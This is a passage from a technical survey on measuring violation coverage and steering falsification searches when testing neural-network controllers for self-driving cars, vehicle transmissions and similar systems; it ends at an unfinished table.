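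The list should also include the requirements that nobody managed to formalise or test. Sun and colleagues identified 60 Chinese traffic rules relevant to a self-driving car. They could express 57 in their specification language but test only 24. One of the three they couldn't express tells drivers to "obey the instructions" of ferry staff, which is too vague to turn into a formula. Most of the other untested rules couldn't be tested for practical reasons. For example, the simulator's maps had no railway crossings, and the driving software had no sensor to detect whether the car's doors were closed.

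LawBreaker found violations of 14 rules, which is 58 percent of those it could test and 23 percent of those that were relevant. The 36 relevant rules it could not test include all 12 that apply to motorways.

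## Computing violation coverage from a set of test runs

Once the list of parts is final, computing violation coverage takes one division. For a specification with parts φ₁ to φₙ and a set of traces T, the formula in Shi and colleagues amounts to:

coverage(T) = (number of parts φᵢ that some trace in T violates) / n

*Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* defines the same ratio for a set of separate safety requirements, so the calculation is the same whether a team starts with a list of requirements or splits one long formula into parts.

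### Fifty runs and four parts

For example, a tester might record 50 runs of the car that must stay in its lane, keep a safe gap, obey the speed limit and not brake too hard. The car leaves its lane in 31 runs and follows too closely in 12, but it never speeds or brakes too hard. If no run breaks two requirements, 43 of the 50 runs fail, which is 86 percent. Coverage is 50 percent, because the runs violate two of the four requirements.

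The share of failed runs and the violation coverage both come from a grid with a row for each run, a column for each part of the specification, and a cross wherever a run violates a part. The share of failed runs depends on how many rows contain a cross, and coverage depends on how many columns do. If some runs violate two parts, one figure can change without the other.

| Overlap between violations | Failed runs | Coverage |
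|---|---|---|
| None | 43 of 50 (86%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| Eight runs both leave the lane and follow too closely | 35 of 50 (70%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| All 12 runs that follow too closely also leave the lane | 31 of 50 (62%) | 2 of 4 (50%) |
| No overlap, except that one run that leaves the lane also speeds | 43 of 50 (86%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |

In each of the first three rows, the car leaves its lane 31 times and follows too closely 12 times, but the share of failed runs falls from 86 to 62 percent across these rows. In the last row, one extra cross in a previously empty column raises coverage by 25 percentage points without changing the share of failed runs.

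The 86 percent is a failure rate only if the tester drew the runs at random. Extra runs can raise coverage but never lower it, so 50 percent coverage after 50 runs is a very different result from 50 percent after 50,000. A report should therefore give the number of runs along with the percentage.

### Checking every part on every run

A program that stops checking at the first violated requirement puts at most one cross in each row. In the last case in the table, it could record the run that left the lane and sped only as a lane departure, and coverage would be 50 percent instead of 75. The result would also depend on which requirement the program checked first.

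Stopping the checks on a run early saves very little. As Camilli and Mirandola (2024) point out in *Multi-requirement Parametric Falsification*, simulations often take a lot of computation, but checking a requirement against a finished simulation takes little. The search in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* targets one requirement at a time but checks every run against all the requirements it has not yet violated. Over 40 test campaigns, it targeted 243 requirements and found violations of 75. Almost a third of these (24) were violated while the search was not targeting them, so a tester who checked only the current target would have missed them.

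Synthify's published algorithm computes robustness only for the part of the specification it is trying to violate, so it can miss runs that violate another part during the search. Checking every part might have raised its coverage with little added computation, although Synthify would have had to confirm the extra violations on the real network.

A simulator that ends the run at a crash can also hide violations. Suppose a run should last 200 steps, but the car leaves its lane at step 60 and hits a barrier at step 70. If the car kept to the speed limit until the crash, we can't tell whether it would have done so for the other 130 steps. The grid needs a third entry, "undecided", because "satisfied" would imply that the car kept to the limit for all 200 steps.

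Ending a run early can also add violations. If the specification also requires the car to reach its destination within 200 steps, every run that ends in a crash violates that part, whatever caused the crash. A single fault in lane keeping could then cause violations of two parts of the specification.

Continuing a simulation after a crash can add violations that are weak evidence about the controller. For example, a car that spins after hitting a barrier may exceed its heading limit. A sensible rule is to let the simulation continue after a lane departure or speeding, stop it at a serious crash, and record the step at which it stopped.

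### Pooling or averaging repeated searches

Searches involve chance, so testers repeat them. They can then pool the traces from all the repetitions and compute coverage once, or compute it for each repetition and take the average.

Average and pooled coverage differ for the lane-keeping system, whose specification has two parts. Shi and colleagues report that Synthify's coverage averaged 90 percent over ten repetitions. Every repetition violated at least one part, so eight must have violated both and two only one. Pooled coverage is 100 percent because it counts every part violated in any repetition.

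For the four-car platoon, the same article gives two figures for what appear to be the same settings. The main results give 76.4 percent, averaged over ten repetitions, while a later table comparing search settings gives 100 percent. Every entry in that table corresponds to a whole number of parts, so its figures probably come from single repetitions or from pooled ones, but the article doesn't specify which.

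Pooling is useful for an engineer who wants to know which violations anyone has found so far. Averages are better for comparing tools, because they estimate what one campaign of a given size will find. Ten pooled campaigns involve ten times as much testing as one, so it is unfair to compare one tool's pooled figure with another's average.

If two campaigns each violate two of a specification's four parts, their average coverage is 50 percent. Their pooled coverage is also 50 percent if they violate the same two parts, but it is 100 percent if the parts they violate don't overlap.

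### Violations that do not recur

Some simulators give different traces for the same input. A test is flaky if it sometimes passes and sometimes fails with the same scenario and controller. In *Simulation Nondeterminism and Its Impact on Flaky Tests for Autonomous Driving Systems*, Osikowicz, McMinn and Shin repeatedly ran 220 short scenarios in CARLA, a widely used driving simulator, and found that 43.6 percent of them were flaky. The rule against colliding with other vehicles was among the rules most affected.

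In MetaDrive, a simpler simulator, only three of 1,000 scenarios were flaky. The two experiments used different controllers and scenarios, so the simulators may not account for the whole difference. *Evaluating the Impact of Flaky Simulators on Testing Autonomous Driving Systems* (Amini, Naseri and Nejati, 2023) also found that flaky tests are common and that they can significantly change the results of randomised searches.

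Some randomness is deliberate, such as variation in how other drivers behave, and a tester can make it repeatable by fixing the random seed. Fixing the seed doesn't remove the variation caused by CARLA's underlying game engine, which runs calculations in parallel and doesn't always finish them in the same order. The system under test can also introduce randomness. *Delta Debugging for Cyber-Physical Systems with Flaky Test Executions* (2026) includes an elevator system whose simulator is deterministic, but whose software assigns elevators with a genetic algorithm, a search method that normally relies on random choices.

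Violation coverage is defined on traces, so a violation that happened once counts even if it never happens again. Whether a team should require a violation to be reproduced before accepting it is a separate decision, which can change the coverage figure. Suppose the car speeds in only one scenario, and in only 20 percent of its runs. A tester who sees this once and requires the next run to confirm it will reject the violation four times out of five, and will then record that part of the specification as never violated. With ten reruns, the chance of seeing the violation again at least once is 89 percent.

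If violations count without confirmation, reruns increase coverage. A violation that occurs in 5 percent of runs has a 64 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 runs, so every tool in a comparison should get the same number of reruns.

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (2022) found that 1 to 5 percent of tests were flaky, depending on the definition of failure, and left them out of its dataset. In a safety campaign, excluding flaky tests could remove the only known violation of a part of the specification. Camilli and Mirandola instead set requirements that limit the probability of a violation, and they estimate that probability by holding the test conditions constant during a simulation.

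Most teams need to report only two figures: coverage from all recorded violations, and coverage from those that recurred within a stated number of reruns. A second simulator can provide further evidence. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) expects results to be less flaky when two simulators agree on them. If they disagree, the violation may still be real, since either simulator could be wrong.

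A tester can also replay a recorded failure. *DeFT* (Huai, Chen and colleagues, 2026) records the messages that pass between the modules of a driving system, then uses them to reconstruct the inputs of the planning module. Its replays deterministically detected the same 658 collision failures as the original simulations. This is useful for debugging, but a replay repeats one recorded history, so a tester can't use it to estimate how often the collision would happen in new runs.

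### Violations found on a substitute for the controller

Some tools search on a faster substitute for the controller or for the whole system, so they can find violations that don't occur in the real system. Synthify's linear formula produced an average of 2.1 such false alarms per 50 search attempts. The quadcopter had the most, with 6.3, and the two platoons and the oscillator had none.

Even one false alarm can distort coverage if it is the only violation recorded for its part of the specification. Lane keeping had an average of one false alarm per 50 attempts, and each of its two parts accounts for 50 percentage points of coverage. Synthify prevents this distortion with a confirming run on the real network. ARIsTEO, a tool in the 2026 falsification competition, also checks its substitute model's failures on the original model. The competition organisers then analyse the submitted inputs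 to confirm that each one violates the requirement, as Khandait and colleagues describe.

The confirming run needs to be checked against every part of the specification, because the real controller may violate a different part from the one its substitute violated. The cross belongs in the column for the part the real controller violated.

### What to record for each part

The grid contains more information than a percentage, and a tester can keep most of it in a short table. The table below continues the example of 50 runs, assuming that a search chose the runs and aimed each at one part of the specification.

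| Part | Runs that violated it | Lowest margin | First violation | Runs aimed at it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay in lane | 31 | -1.4 m | Run 2 | 30 |
| Keep a safe gap | 12 | -3.0 m | Run 17 | 12 |
| Obey the speed limit | 0 | +0.5 km/h | None | 8 |
| Don't brake too hard | 0 | +3.1 m/s² | None | 0 |

The last two parts contribute equally little to coverage, but a search of only eight runs brought the car within 0.5 km/h of speeding, while no run was aimed at making it brake hard.

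Margins should be in their original units. Search tools often rescale them to compare metres with degrees. For example, the method in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* divides each margin by the largest absolute value it reaches during the run. A rescaled margin of -0.5 can therefore mean ten centimetres in one run and a metre in another.

The same work reports the lowest robustness that each of its two search methods reached in the 380 cases where neither violated the requirement. The method that targets one requirement at a time reached a lower value in 211 cases, the simpler method, which tries extreme inputs and then random ones, did so in 129, and they tied in 40. The article warns that a lower value doesn't necessarily mean a violation is closer, so robustness can help decide where to search next but shouldn't count as a partial violation.

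Averaging the number of simulations before the first violation requires a rule for requirements that were never violated. On the easiest version of the benchmark, the simpler method took 137.0 simulations on average and the aimed method 262.3, counting only the requirements that each method violated. If each requirement without a violation counts as 3,000 simulations, the full budget, the averages are 546.0 and 575.2. The simpler method is almost twice as fast under the first rule but only about 5 percent faster under the second. The gap is smaller under the second rule because the aimed method violated slightly more of the 16 requirements, 15.5 on average against 14.9, so fewer of its requirements counted as 3,000.

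### Coverage of the network and its inputs

Other "coverage" metrics measure how widely the tests explored, whether or not they found violations. *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* divides them into coverage of a network's internal states, its inputs and its outputs. The rationale is that wider exploration is more likely to reveal errors.

The most relevant example for closed-loop controllers is the tool FalsifAI (spelled "FalsifyAI" in the survey). *FalsifAI* (2023) argues that robustness gives a search information only about the system's output, not about whether the tests have explored how the network behaves over many consecutive steps. It therefore introduces eight criteria that track the activity of individual neurons over time.

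| Criterion | What a neuron must do in at least one test |
|---|---|
| Instant neuron coverage | Exceed a set output level at some moment |
| Instant top-k coverage | Be among the k most active neurons in its layer at some moment |
| Timed neuron coverage | Stay above the set level for a minimum time |
| Timed top-k coverage | Stay among the k most active for a minimum time |
| Positive and negative differential coverage (two criteria) | Raise or lower its output by a set amount within a time interval |
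| Monotonic increase and decrease coverage (two criteria) | Keep raising or lowering its output throughout an interval |

In *FalsifAI*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues tested their tool, which uses these criteria to guide its search, on 18 neural-network controllers for adaptive cruise control, engine fuel control and a power converter, with six specifications in total. It clearly outperformed Breach and S-TaLiRo, two established falsification tools. Guiding the search with the neuron criteria also worked better overall than guiding it with coverage of the input space, though not always. In a count of benchmarks for each kind of guidance, input coverage scored one and the neuron criteria scored between two and five, with timed top-k coverage highest.

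These experiments measured how often a search found any violation, so they don't show whether the extra exploration led to violations of more parts of the specification. Neuron coverage and violation coverage can also differ widely. A controller that meets all its requirements has a violation coverage of zero after any amount of testing, but its neuron coverage may be close to 100 percent. Another controller might violate every part of the specification in one short run that activates only a few of its neurons.

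A tester can measure coverage of the input space by dividing the range of each input into intervals and counting the combinations that at least one test has used. This works well for the self-driving car's two starting values, since ten intervals for each give only 100 combinations. The transmission benchmark has ten throttle and brake settings. Even three intervals for each give 3¹⁰, or 59,049, combinations, and the competition's usual limit of 1,500 simulations can cover at most about 2.5 percent of them. Most of these combinations may be harmless, and a search spread thinly across them could easily miss full throttle with no braking, the one combination that takes the car past 120.

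### Different traces and different causes

Violation coverage also does not distinguish between violations of the same part of the specification. Osikowicz and colleagues describe a car that takes slightly different paths in two runs but drives through a red light in both. Both runs count as the same type of failure.

Trace diversity measures this variation. Jouve-Genty, Su and colleagues (2026), in *STLts-Div*, present a tool that generates sets of traces that satisfy an STL formula but differ from each other as much as possible. To get violations of a requirement, a user would give the tool the requirement's negation. The tool offers three ways to make the traces differ:

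- Boolean distance divides each trace into time intervals and counts how often a piece of the formula is true in one trace and false in the other.
- Randomised Boolean distance draws a random pattern of true and false values and looks for the trace that differs from it most.
- Value distance adds up the differences between the signals themselves, such as position and speed, at a series of shared time points.

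These methods were compared with the list of solutions that the optimisation software normally returns. Each method generated eight traces, and the distances between all 28 pairs were added up. For three benchmarks that describe near-collisions between two cars, the ordinary list had a total distance of zero, so all eight traces were identical. Value distance gave totals of 1.5 to 4.8 million on these benchmarks and was usually the fastest of the three new methods.

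The tool needs a mathematical model of the system that fits its optimisation method, so it can't treat a neural-network controller as a black box. A tester could still use the distance score on traces from any simulator, but the total grows with the number of traces, even when the new ones are copies. For example, two traces that are 10 units apart have a total of 10, and adding a copy of either one raises it to 20. So it makes sense to compare only sets of the same size, as Jouve-Genty and colleagues did. They also considered measuring coverage of all possible traces, but rejected this as computationally intractable because there are infinitely many.

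A high diversity score doesn't imply high violation coverage, since eight very different traces may all violate the same part. Neither measure shows how many faults the controller has. Suppose a car travelling at 30 km/h must stay within 2.0 metres of the centreline. In one run, it steers one degree too far to the left throughout and crosses the limit after about 14 seconds. In another, it starts at 20 degrees to the road, corrects too slowly and crosses the same limit in about a second. Both runs violate the left-hand distance limit, so coverage counts one part, but they probably have different causes, with a small constant bias in the first and a weak response to large angles in the second.

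The distance between these two traces would be large, so an engineer might look at them separately. But the same steering bias also produces distant traces if one run starts near the left edge of the road and the other near the right. Grouping violations by distance can therefore split one fault into several groups, or group two faults together if their traces look alike.

A more direct test is to repair one suspected cause and rerun every input that led to a violation. If the engineer removes the steering bias and the car still leaves the road from a 20-degree start, the bias can't be the whole explanation. If the repair involves retraining and both violations disappear, they might still have had separate causes, because retraining can change how the network responds to every input.

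## Why a search on the whole specification keeps finding the same violation

A search that minimises the robustness of a whole specification can keep finding the same violation for two reasons. It moves towards whichever part is easiest to violate, and when the parts have different units, one part's margin can hide changes in another's. Changing the number that the search minimises can largely fix the units problem, but the search will still tend to move towards the easiest part.

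### Following the easiest part

The self-driving car has a left-hand and a right-hand distance limit, both in metres, so a difference in units can't affect the comparison between them. Suppose that in one run the car starts on the centreline and drifts 1.5 metres to the left. Its smallest margin is 0.5 metres on the left and 2.0 metres on the right, so the robustness of the two limits together is the smaller of these, 0.5. If a new starting state takes the car 0.1 metres further left, robustness falls to 0.4 and the search keeps the change. If another starting state takes the car 1.5 metres to the left again, but also 0.1 metres to the right of the centreline, robustness stays at 0.5, although the car has come closer to the right-hand limit.

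The search therefore moves toward the left-hand limit and stops when the car crosses it. The next attempt starts from a new random state, which may lead to the right-hand limit instead. But if 99 percent of random starts lead to the left-hand limit, 50 attempts have a 61 percent chance of never crossing the right-hand one, and it takes about 460 attempts to bring that chance below 1 percent. This may be why PSY-TaLiRo's coverage on CartPole was no higher after ten minutes than after 50 attempts, even though it found twice as many violations.

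A part that no input can violate can also attract the search. *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks* (Peltomäki and Porres, 2022) uses a test problem in which three artificial functions of three inputs stand for the margins of three parts. Two of the functions never fall below 5, and the third falls to -3 when every input is 7. When every input is about 4.7, the first function is at its minimum of 5 and the third is about 14, so robustness is 5. Raising all three inputs together to 7 would reach the violation, but robustness would first climb to about 8. A search that rejects most increases in robustness can easily get stuck at 5.

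### When units hide a change

Among the competition's rules for the transmission car, Ernst and colleagues list that the engine must stay below 4,750 revolutions per minute (rpm) for 10 seconds and that the car must stay below 120 mph for 20 seconds. Suppose a tester joins these rules with "and". In one run the engine reaches 3,950 rpm and the car reaches 105 mph, so the margins are 800 and 15, and the minimum is 15. In the next run the engine reaches 4,700 rpm and the car reaches 105 mph again. The engine's margin has fallen from 800 to 50, but the minimum is still 15.

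The search ranks the two runs equally. The engine affects robustness only above 4,735 rpm, where its margin drops below 15. This range shrinks as the car gets faster, and at 119 mph the engine affects robustness only once it comes within 1 rpm of its limit.

Zhang, Hasuo and Arcaini (2019), in *Multi-Armed Bandits for Boolean Connectives in Hybrid System Falsification (Extended Version)*, call this the scale problem and point out that it depends on the choice of units. In revolutions per hour, the engine's margins would be 48,000 and 3,000, which would make the mismatch 60 times worse even though the car is the same.

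In one experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a car had to stay below a speed limit and keep its engine below 4,780 rpm. They tested eight versions of this requirement, each with a speed limit that was harder to break than the last. The engine limit never changed, so it was as easy to break in the last version as in the first. Yet Breach, minimising the joint robustness, found a violation in 23 of 30 attempts on the first version and in only 6 of 30 on the last. When Zhang and colleagues kept the same optimiser but aimed each step at one of the two parts, it found a violation in at least 26 of 30 attempts on every version. Breach probably kept trying to break the speed limit because the joint robustness hid the engine's margin.

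With "and", the part with the smaller numbers masks the other as long as the run satisfies both. When a run violates both, the part with the larger numbers masks the other. At 5,000 rpm and 125 mph, for example, the margins are -250 and -5, so the minimum reflects only the engine. Sato, Waga and Hasuo (2020) describe this reversed masking in *Constrained Optimization for Hybrid System Falsification and Application to Conjunctive Synthesis*. They search for inputs that satisfy several conflicting requirements at once, and early in the search a run may violate all of them.

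For "or" and "implies", robustness is the larger of the two values instead of the smaller. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a car that must go faster than 20 whenever its engine is above 4,000 rpm. When the engine is at 2,000 rpm and the speed is 30, the two values are 2,000 (4,000 − 2,000) and 10 (30 − 20). Robustness at that moment is 2,000, and slowing the car down doesn't change it.

On the self-driving car, PSY-TaLiRo found violations of both heading limits and neither distance limit, probably because the heading limits were easier to violate. Units are an unlikely explanation. If the tool measured the heading in degrees, the distance margin (at most 2.0) would almost always be the smaller one, and masking would have steered the search towards the distance limits. In radians, the heading limit is 1.57, so the two margins would be of similar size.

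### Normalising each margin

The simplest fix is to divide each margin by its limit. In the first run of the transmission car, this gives 800/4,750, or 0.168, for the engine and 15/120, or 0.125, for the speed. In the second run, it gives 0.011 for the engine and 0.125 for the speed. The minimum falls from 0.125 to 0.011, so the search now ranks the second run as closer to a violation.

Part of the change remains hidden, because the engine's scaled margin is the smaller one only when its unscaled margin is below 594 rpm. A fall from 800 to 594 rpm still leaves the minimum at 0.125. Peltomäki and Porres point out that masking can persist after scaling, as do Mathesen, Pedrielli and Fainekos in *Efficient Optimization-Based Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems with Multiple Conjunctive Requirements*.

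Dividing by the limit is also impossible when the limit is zero, as in the competition's rule that an F-16's altitude must stay above 0. The tester must then use some knowledge of the system to choose another scale, such as the range of altitudes expected in the test.

*Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* divides each margin by its largest absolute value in the run, which requires no such knowledge. If a margin is 5, -15 and 20 at three moments, the scaled values are 0.25, -0.75 and 1. Scaled values always lie between -1 and 1 and keep their original signs, so scaling doesn't change whether a requirement is violated.

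This scale differs between runs, so the search can rank them wrongly. Suppose two runs of the self-driving car both come within 0.3 metres of the right-hand limit. One starts on the centreline and never goes left of it, so its largest margin is 2.0 metres and its lowest scaled margin is 0.15. The other starts 1.0 metre from the limit and never moves further away, so its lowest scaled margin is 0.3. The search would rank the first run higher, although both came equally close.

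Sato and colleagues compare candidate inputs by their rank on each requirement instead of by their margins, so the choice of units doesn't matter. For example, converting rpm to revolutions per hour multiplies every engine-speed margin by 60 but leaves the ranking unchanged. They developed this method for satisfying requirements, though, not for violating them.

### Additive robustness

Another fix is to replace the minimum with a formula that depends on every margin. *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* uses additive robustness, which defines the robustness of "A and B" as follows, where a and b are the robustness values of A and B.

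| Values of a and b | Additive robustness of "A and B" |
|---|---|
| Both positive | 1 / (1/a + 1/b) |
| Both negative | a + b |
| One positive, one negative | The negative value |
| Either is zero | 0 |

The formula gives 1 / (1/800 + 1/15), or 14.7, for the first run of the transmission car and 1 / (1/50 + 1/15), or 11.5, for the second. The table compares the four objectives on these two runs.

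| Objective | Margins of 800 rpm and 15 mph | Margins of 50 rpm and 15 mph |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 15 | 15 |
| Minimum of scaled margins | 0.125 | 0.011 |
| Additive | 14.7 | 11.5 |
| Additive with scaled margins | 0.072 | 0.0097 |

Without scaling, additive robustness responds only weakly to the engine margin. At margins of 800 rpm and 15 mph, a change of 1 mph affects the result about 2,800 times as much as a change of 1 rpm. Zhang and colleagues doubt that any fixed formula for combining the margins can avoid the scale problem. Scaling and adding work better together, and *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* uses both. When the engine margin falls from 800 to 594 rpm, the scaled minimum does not change, but the scaled additive value drops from 0.072 to 0.063.

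"Always" joins the requirement at every time step with "and", so its additive value depends on the number of time steps. If the speed margin is 15 throughout a 20-second run, 200 time steps give an additive value of 15/200, or 0.075, while 2,000 shorter steps give 0.0075. Ramezani, Lidén Eddeland and colleagues correct for this in *Multiple Objective Functions for Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2020) by dividing positive values by the length of a time step and multiplying negative values by it. Both simulations then give 0.75.

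Even with this correction, additive robustness can rank the wrong run as closer to a violation. Suppose a second run has a speed margin of 5 for a tenth of a second and 100 for the rest of the 20 seconds. Its additive value is about 4.6, so the search would select the run that stays 15 mph below the limit throughout, whose value is lower, at 0.75. Ranking the runs by their minimum margin correctly shows that the second came closer to speeding.

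*Evaluating Optimization Solvers and Robust Semantics for Simulation-Based Falsification* (2020) compared four optimisers and three objectives, and found that the best choice depends on both the model and the specification. Ramezani and colleagues compute both the minimum and the additive value after every simulation, which adds little computation, and let the search switch between them. One version of their method follows whichever objective varies more among the best points so far, since a nearly constant objective gives the search no direction. On three benchmark systems, switching was more successful overall than using either objective alone.

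### A separate model for each part

Some searches build a statistical model, often a Gaussian process, that predicts the robustness of untested inputs and gives the uncertainty of each prediction. Bayesian optimisation uses this model to choose the next input, balancing low predicted robustness against high uncertainty. If the model is trained only on the minimum robustness across the parts of the specification, the part with the lowest value still masks the others.

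Mathesen and colleagues fit a separate Gaussian process to each part. Their method, minimum Bayesian optimisation (minBO), works as follows.

1. Run the system on a set of inputs spread across the permitted range, and record every part's margin in every run.
2. Fit one Gaussian process to each part's margins.
3. For each part, find the input with the highest expected improvement on y*, the lowest margin that any part has reached in any run.
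4. Compare these inputs, and run the one with the highest expected improvement.
5. Add the new run's margins to all the models and go back to step 2, until the budget runs out.

For part i and input x, the expected improvement is:

EIᵢ(x) = (y* − mᵢ) · Φ(z) + sᵢ · p(z), with z = (y* − mᵢ) / sᵢ

Here mᵢ is the predicted margin at x, and sᵢ is the standard deviation of that prediction. Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z, and p(z) is its density at z. The published formula for step 4 takes the maximum over the inputs themselves, which appears to be a mistake. Peltomäki and Porres restate the rule as choosing the highest expected improvement.

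Suppose the lowest margin so far is 15. For one input, the speed model predicts a margin of 12 with an uncertainty of 2, which gives an expected improvement of 3.1. For another, the engine model predicts 50 with an uncertainty of 100, which gives 24.8. minBO would run the second input, although a search on the minimum might never have explored the engine margin. However, the rule compares rpm with mph, and it picks the second input partly because rpm values are larger, so it makes sense to scale the margins first.

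Mathesen and colleagues compared minBO with ordinary Bayesian optimisation on two systems, with up to 300 simulations per attempt. The first was the transmission car with its three joint speed rules. The second was the F-16's ground-collision avoidance system, with three requirements: the jet must not hit the ground, the autopilot must switch off at some point, and roll and pitch must be stable when the autopilot switches off.

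| System | Models | Successful attempts | Mean simulations | Median simulations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transmission | One per part (minBO) | 48 of 50 | 68.7 | 61 |
| Transmission | One for the minimum | 49 of 50 | 65.8 | 57 |
| F-16 | One per part (minBO) | 50 of 50 | 16.3 | 16 |
| F-16 | One for the minimum | 38 of 50 | 24.5 | 21.5 |

The two methods did equally well on the transmission, where the three rules have margins of similar size. minBO was clearly better on the F-16, where the values for roll and pitch are so much smaller than those for altitude that they hide the altitude values. The means include only successful attempts. If each failure counts as 300 simulations, the F-16 means are 16.3 and 90.6. But violating any requirement counted as a success, so these results don't show whether minBO found more kinds of violation.

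Separate models also help when the search focuses on parts of the specification that can't be violated. On their problem with three functions, Peltomäki and Porres used neural networks to propose inputs and predict robustness. With 80 runs per attempt, they found the violation in 16 of 50 attempts using a single model of the minimum, and in 39 of 50 using separate models.

*An Active Learning Approach to the Falsification of Black Box Cyber-Physical Systems* (Silvetti, Policriti and Bortolussi, 2017) reports a similar result for an example with one input and a two-part specification. One part has a smooth margin that comes close to zero but never reaches it. The other part's margin has narrow dips below zero. With a single model, the search took 55 evaluations on average to find a violation, because it kept sampling where the smooth part's margin was lowest. With two separate models, it took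 about 17. The standard deviations were 45 and 8, so the search with a single model was also much less predictable. The printed formulas probably contain a misprint, because they make the smooth part's margin the larger one everywhere, and the search could not then have been drawn to its lowest point.

The method combines the models through probabilities, which have no units. If an input has a 90 percent chance of satisfying one part and an 80 percent chance of satisfying the other, its chance of violating at least one is 1 - 0.9 × 0.8, or 28 percent, assuming the two are independent. The search samples new inputs in proportion to this chance.

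Extra models take time to fit. On one transmission requirement, the method of Silvetti and colleagues needed an average of 8.5 simulations, compared with 13.6 for another Gaussian-process method, but took 9.1 seconds rather than 4.1. When one simulation takes minutes or hours, running fewer simulations matters far more than the extra fitting time. minBO's modelling time grows in proportion to the number of parts, but it needs only one simulation per step because each simulation updates every model.

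### After the first violation

An objective without masking can still lead a search back to the part of the specification that is easiest to violate. Suppose the transmission car reaches 125 mph with its engine at 4,700 rpm. The margins are -5 for road speed and 50 for engine speed, so the minimum is -5. Additive robustness is also -5, because it ignores positive margins when another is negative. If the next run takes the engine to 4,749 rpm at the same road speed, neither objective changes, whether or not the margins are divided by their limits. From here, the search can improve either objective only by driving the car faster, until the engine exceeds its own limit by chance.

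minBO has the same difficulty, because it measures improvement from the lowest margin so far, now -5. If its engine model predicted almost with certainty that some input would exceed the engine limit by 3 rpm, the expected improvement would be practically zero, although this would be the first violation of that part. The method of Silvetti and colleagues can collect several violations, but it keeps favouring inputs that are likely to violate something, including those close to violations it has already found. They suggest giving the search a memory of the areas it has visited, but leave this for future work.

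Restarting the search after the first violation doesn't solve the problem either, because the new search is just as likely as the last to find that violation. Peltomäki and Porres argue that a search should concentrate on whichever requirement is easiest to violate, which is sensible if the tester needs only one violation. *Unified Search for Multi Requirement Falsification for Cyber Physical Systems* (2025) also searches all the requirements together as a single conjunction, to avoid the repeated computation of testing them in turn.

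A tester who wants violations of every part of the specification needs a rule for when the search should move on. The method in *Multi-Requirement Testing Using Focused Falsification* removes each requirement from the search once a run has violated it. With the speed limit removed, the run at 4,700 rpm has a robustness of 50 and the run at 4,749 rpm a robustness of 1, so the search can now progress towards violating the engine limit.

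## Dividing the test budget among the parts

A tester who drops each part of the specification once a run has violated it must still choose which part to try next. Simulation time is limited, some parts take much more searching than others, and some may be impossible to violate. The simplest rule is to take the parts in turn, while the most elaborate rules use results from the search to estimate which part is closest to a violation. Several of these rules come from work that aimed to find only one violation, so copying them unchanged can result in low coverage.

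### One violation or one of every kind

*Learning test generators for cyber-physical systems* (2024) points out that falsification algorithms traditionally aim for a single violating test. Peltomäki and Porres therefore steer their search towards the part that is easiest to violate. A tester who wants high coverage can also start with that part, but should move on to the others after the first violation.

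Suppose a specification has two parts and the budget allows 50 search attempts. An attempt aimed at part A succeeds half the time, and an attempt aimed at part B succeeds 2 percent of the time.

| Rule | Chance of violating A | Chance of violating B |
|---|---|---|
| Aim every attempt at A | Almost 100% | 0% |
| Aim 25 attempts at each part | Almost 100% | 40% |
| Aim at A until a run violates it, then at B | Almost 100% | 62% |

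The table assumes that attempts aimed at A never violate B by accident. All three rules would have a high falsification success rate on A, but only the last one stops testing a part once further attempts on it cannot increase coverage.

### Equal shares and random choice

The simplest rule gives every part the same number of runs:

1. Divide the budget by the number of parts.
2. Aim that many runs at each part in turn, and check every run against all the parts.
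3. When a run violates a part, share out that part's unused runs among the parts that remain.

This adds very little computation. Ul Haq and colleagues object to fixed shares because the whole share given to a requirement that no run can violate is wasted, and because with many requirements the shares may be too small to test any of them thoroughly. The eight-car platoon has 30 parts, so a budget of 1,500 runs would give each part 50, half as many as a single Synthify search attempt can use.

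Working in rounds reduces the waste. In each round, the tester aims one attempt at each part that no run has violated yet. Parts that are easy to violate drop out early, so later rounds go to the hard ones.

Random choice gives every part the same probability of being picked for each attempt. It takes as little computation as taking turns, but it leaves some parts untried when the budget is small. With 30 parts and 50 attempts, five or six parts go untried on average. Trying all 30 takes about 120 attempts on average, compared with 30 when taking turns.

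### Synthify's mixture of random and greedy choice

Synthify uses an epsilon-greedy rule, which chooses at random with probability epsilon and otherwise takes the option that looks best so far. Shi and colleagues set epsilon to 0.9, so nine choices in ten are random. The search works as follows:

1. Draw a random number between 0 and 1. If it is below epsilon, pick any part at random.
2. Otherwise, pick the part with the lowest robustness in the searches so far.
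3. Search for a violation of that part by simulated annealing, with a simple linear formula steering the plant in place of the neural network.
4. When a run with the formula violates the part, repeat the run with the real network.
5. If the real network also violates the part, report the input and end the attempt. If it doesn't, adjust the formula to match the network more closely on that input.

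For the self-driving car, the formula is:

steering = 0.207 × heading − 0.313 × distance − 0.272

Synthify finds these coefficients before the search begins. It starts from random values and creates 50 variations by adding random noise. It then compares each variation's output with the network's and adjusts the coefficients according to how closely the outputs match. It repeats this until the outputs are close enough or it reaches a set number of rounds.

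On average, 50 attempts took 97.0 seconds, including 9.1 seconds to build the formula and 5.0 to run the network. Simulating the plant was now the slowest step, at 64.3 seconds, so a faster stand-in for the controller can't speed up the search much further. ARIsTEO avoids this limit because it replaces the whole model, including the plant, with an approximation, as Khandait and colleagues describe.

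The formula can be useful without closely matching the network. On a scale from 0 to 1, its output differed from the network's by 0.19 on average. The oscillator had the largest difference (0.40) but no false alarms, while the quadcopter had one of the smallest (0.10) and the most false alarms.

The confirming run removes false alarms, but it can't recover violations that the formula doesn't reproduce. If the formula keeps the car on the road from a starting state where the network would leave it, Synthify never runs the network from that state. When Synthify finds no violation of a part, the reason may therefore be that the formula is safer than the network on that part.

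### How much randomness helps

Shi and colleagues tested values of epsilon from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, with 50 attempts on each of their eight systems. Their published averages don't match their figures for the individual systems, so the table below also gives recalculated averages and the number of parts violated across all eight systems.

| Epsilon | Average coverage, as printed | Average coverage, recalculated | Parts violated, out of 67 |
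|---|---|---|---|
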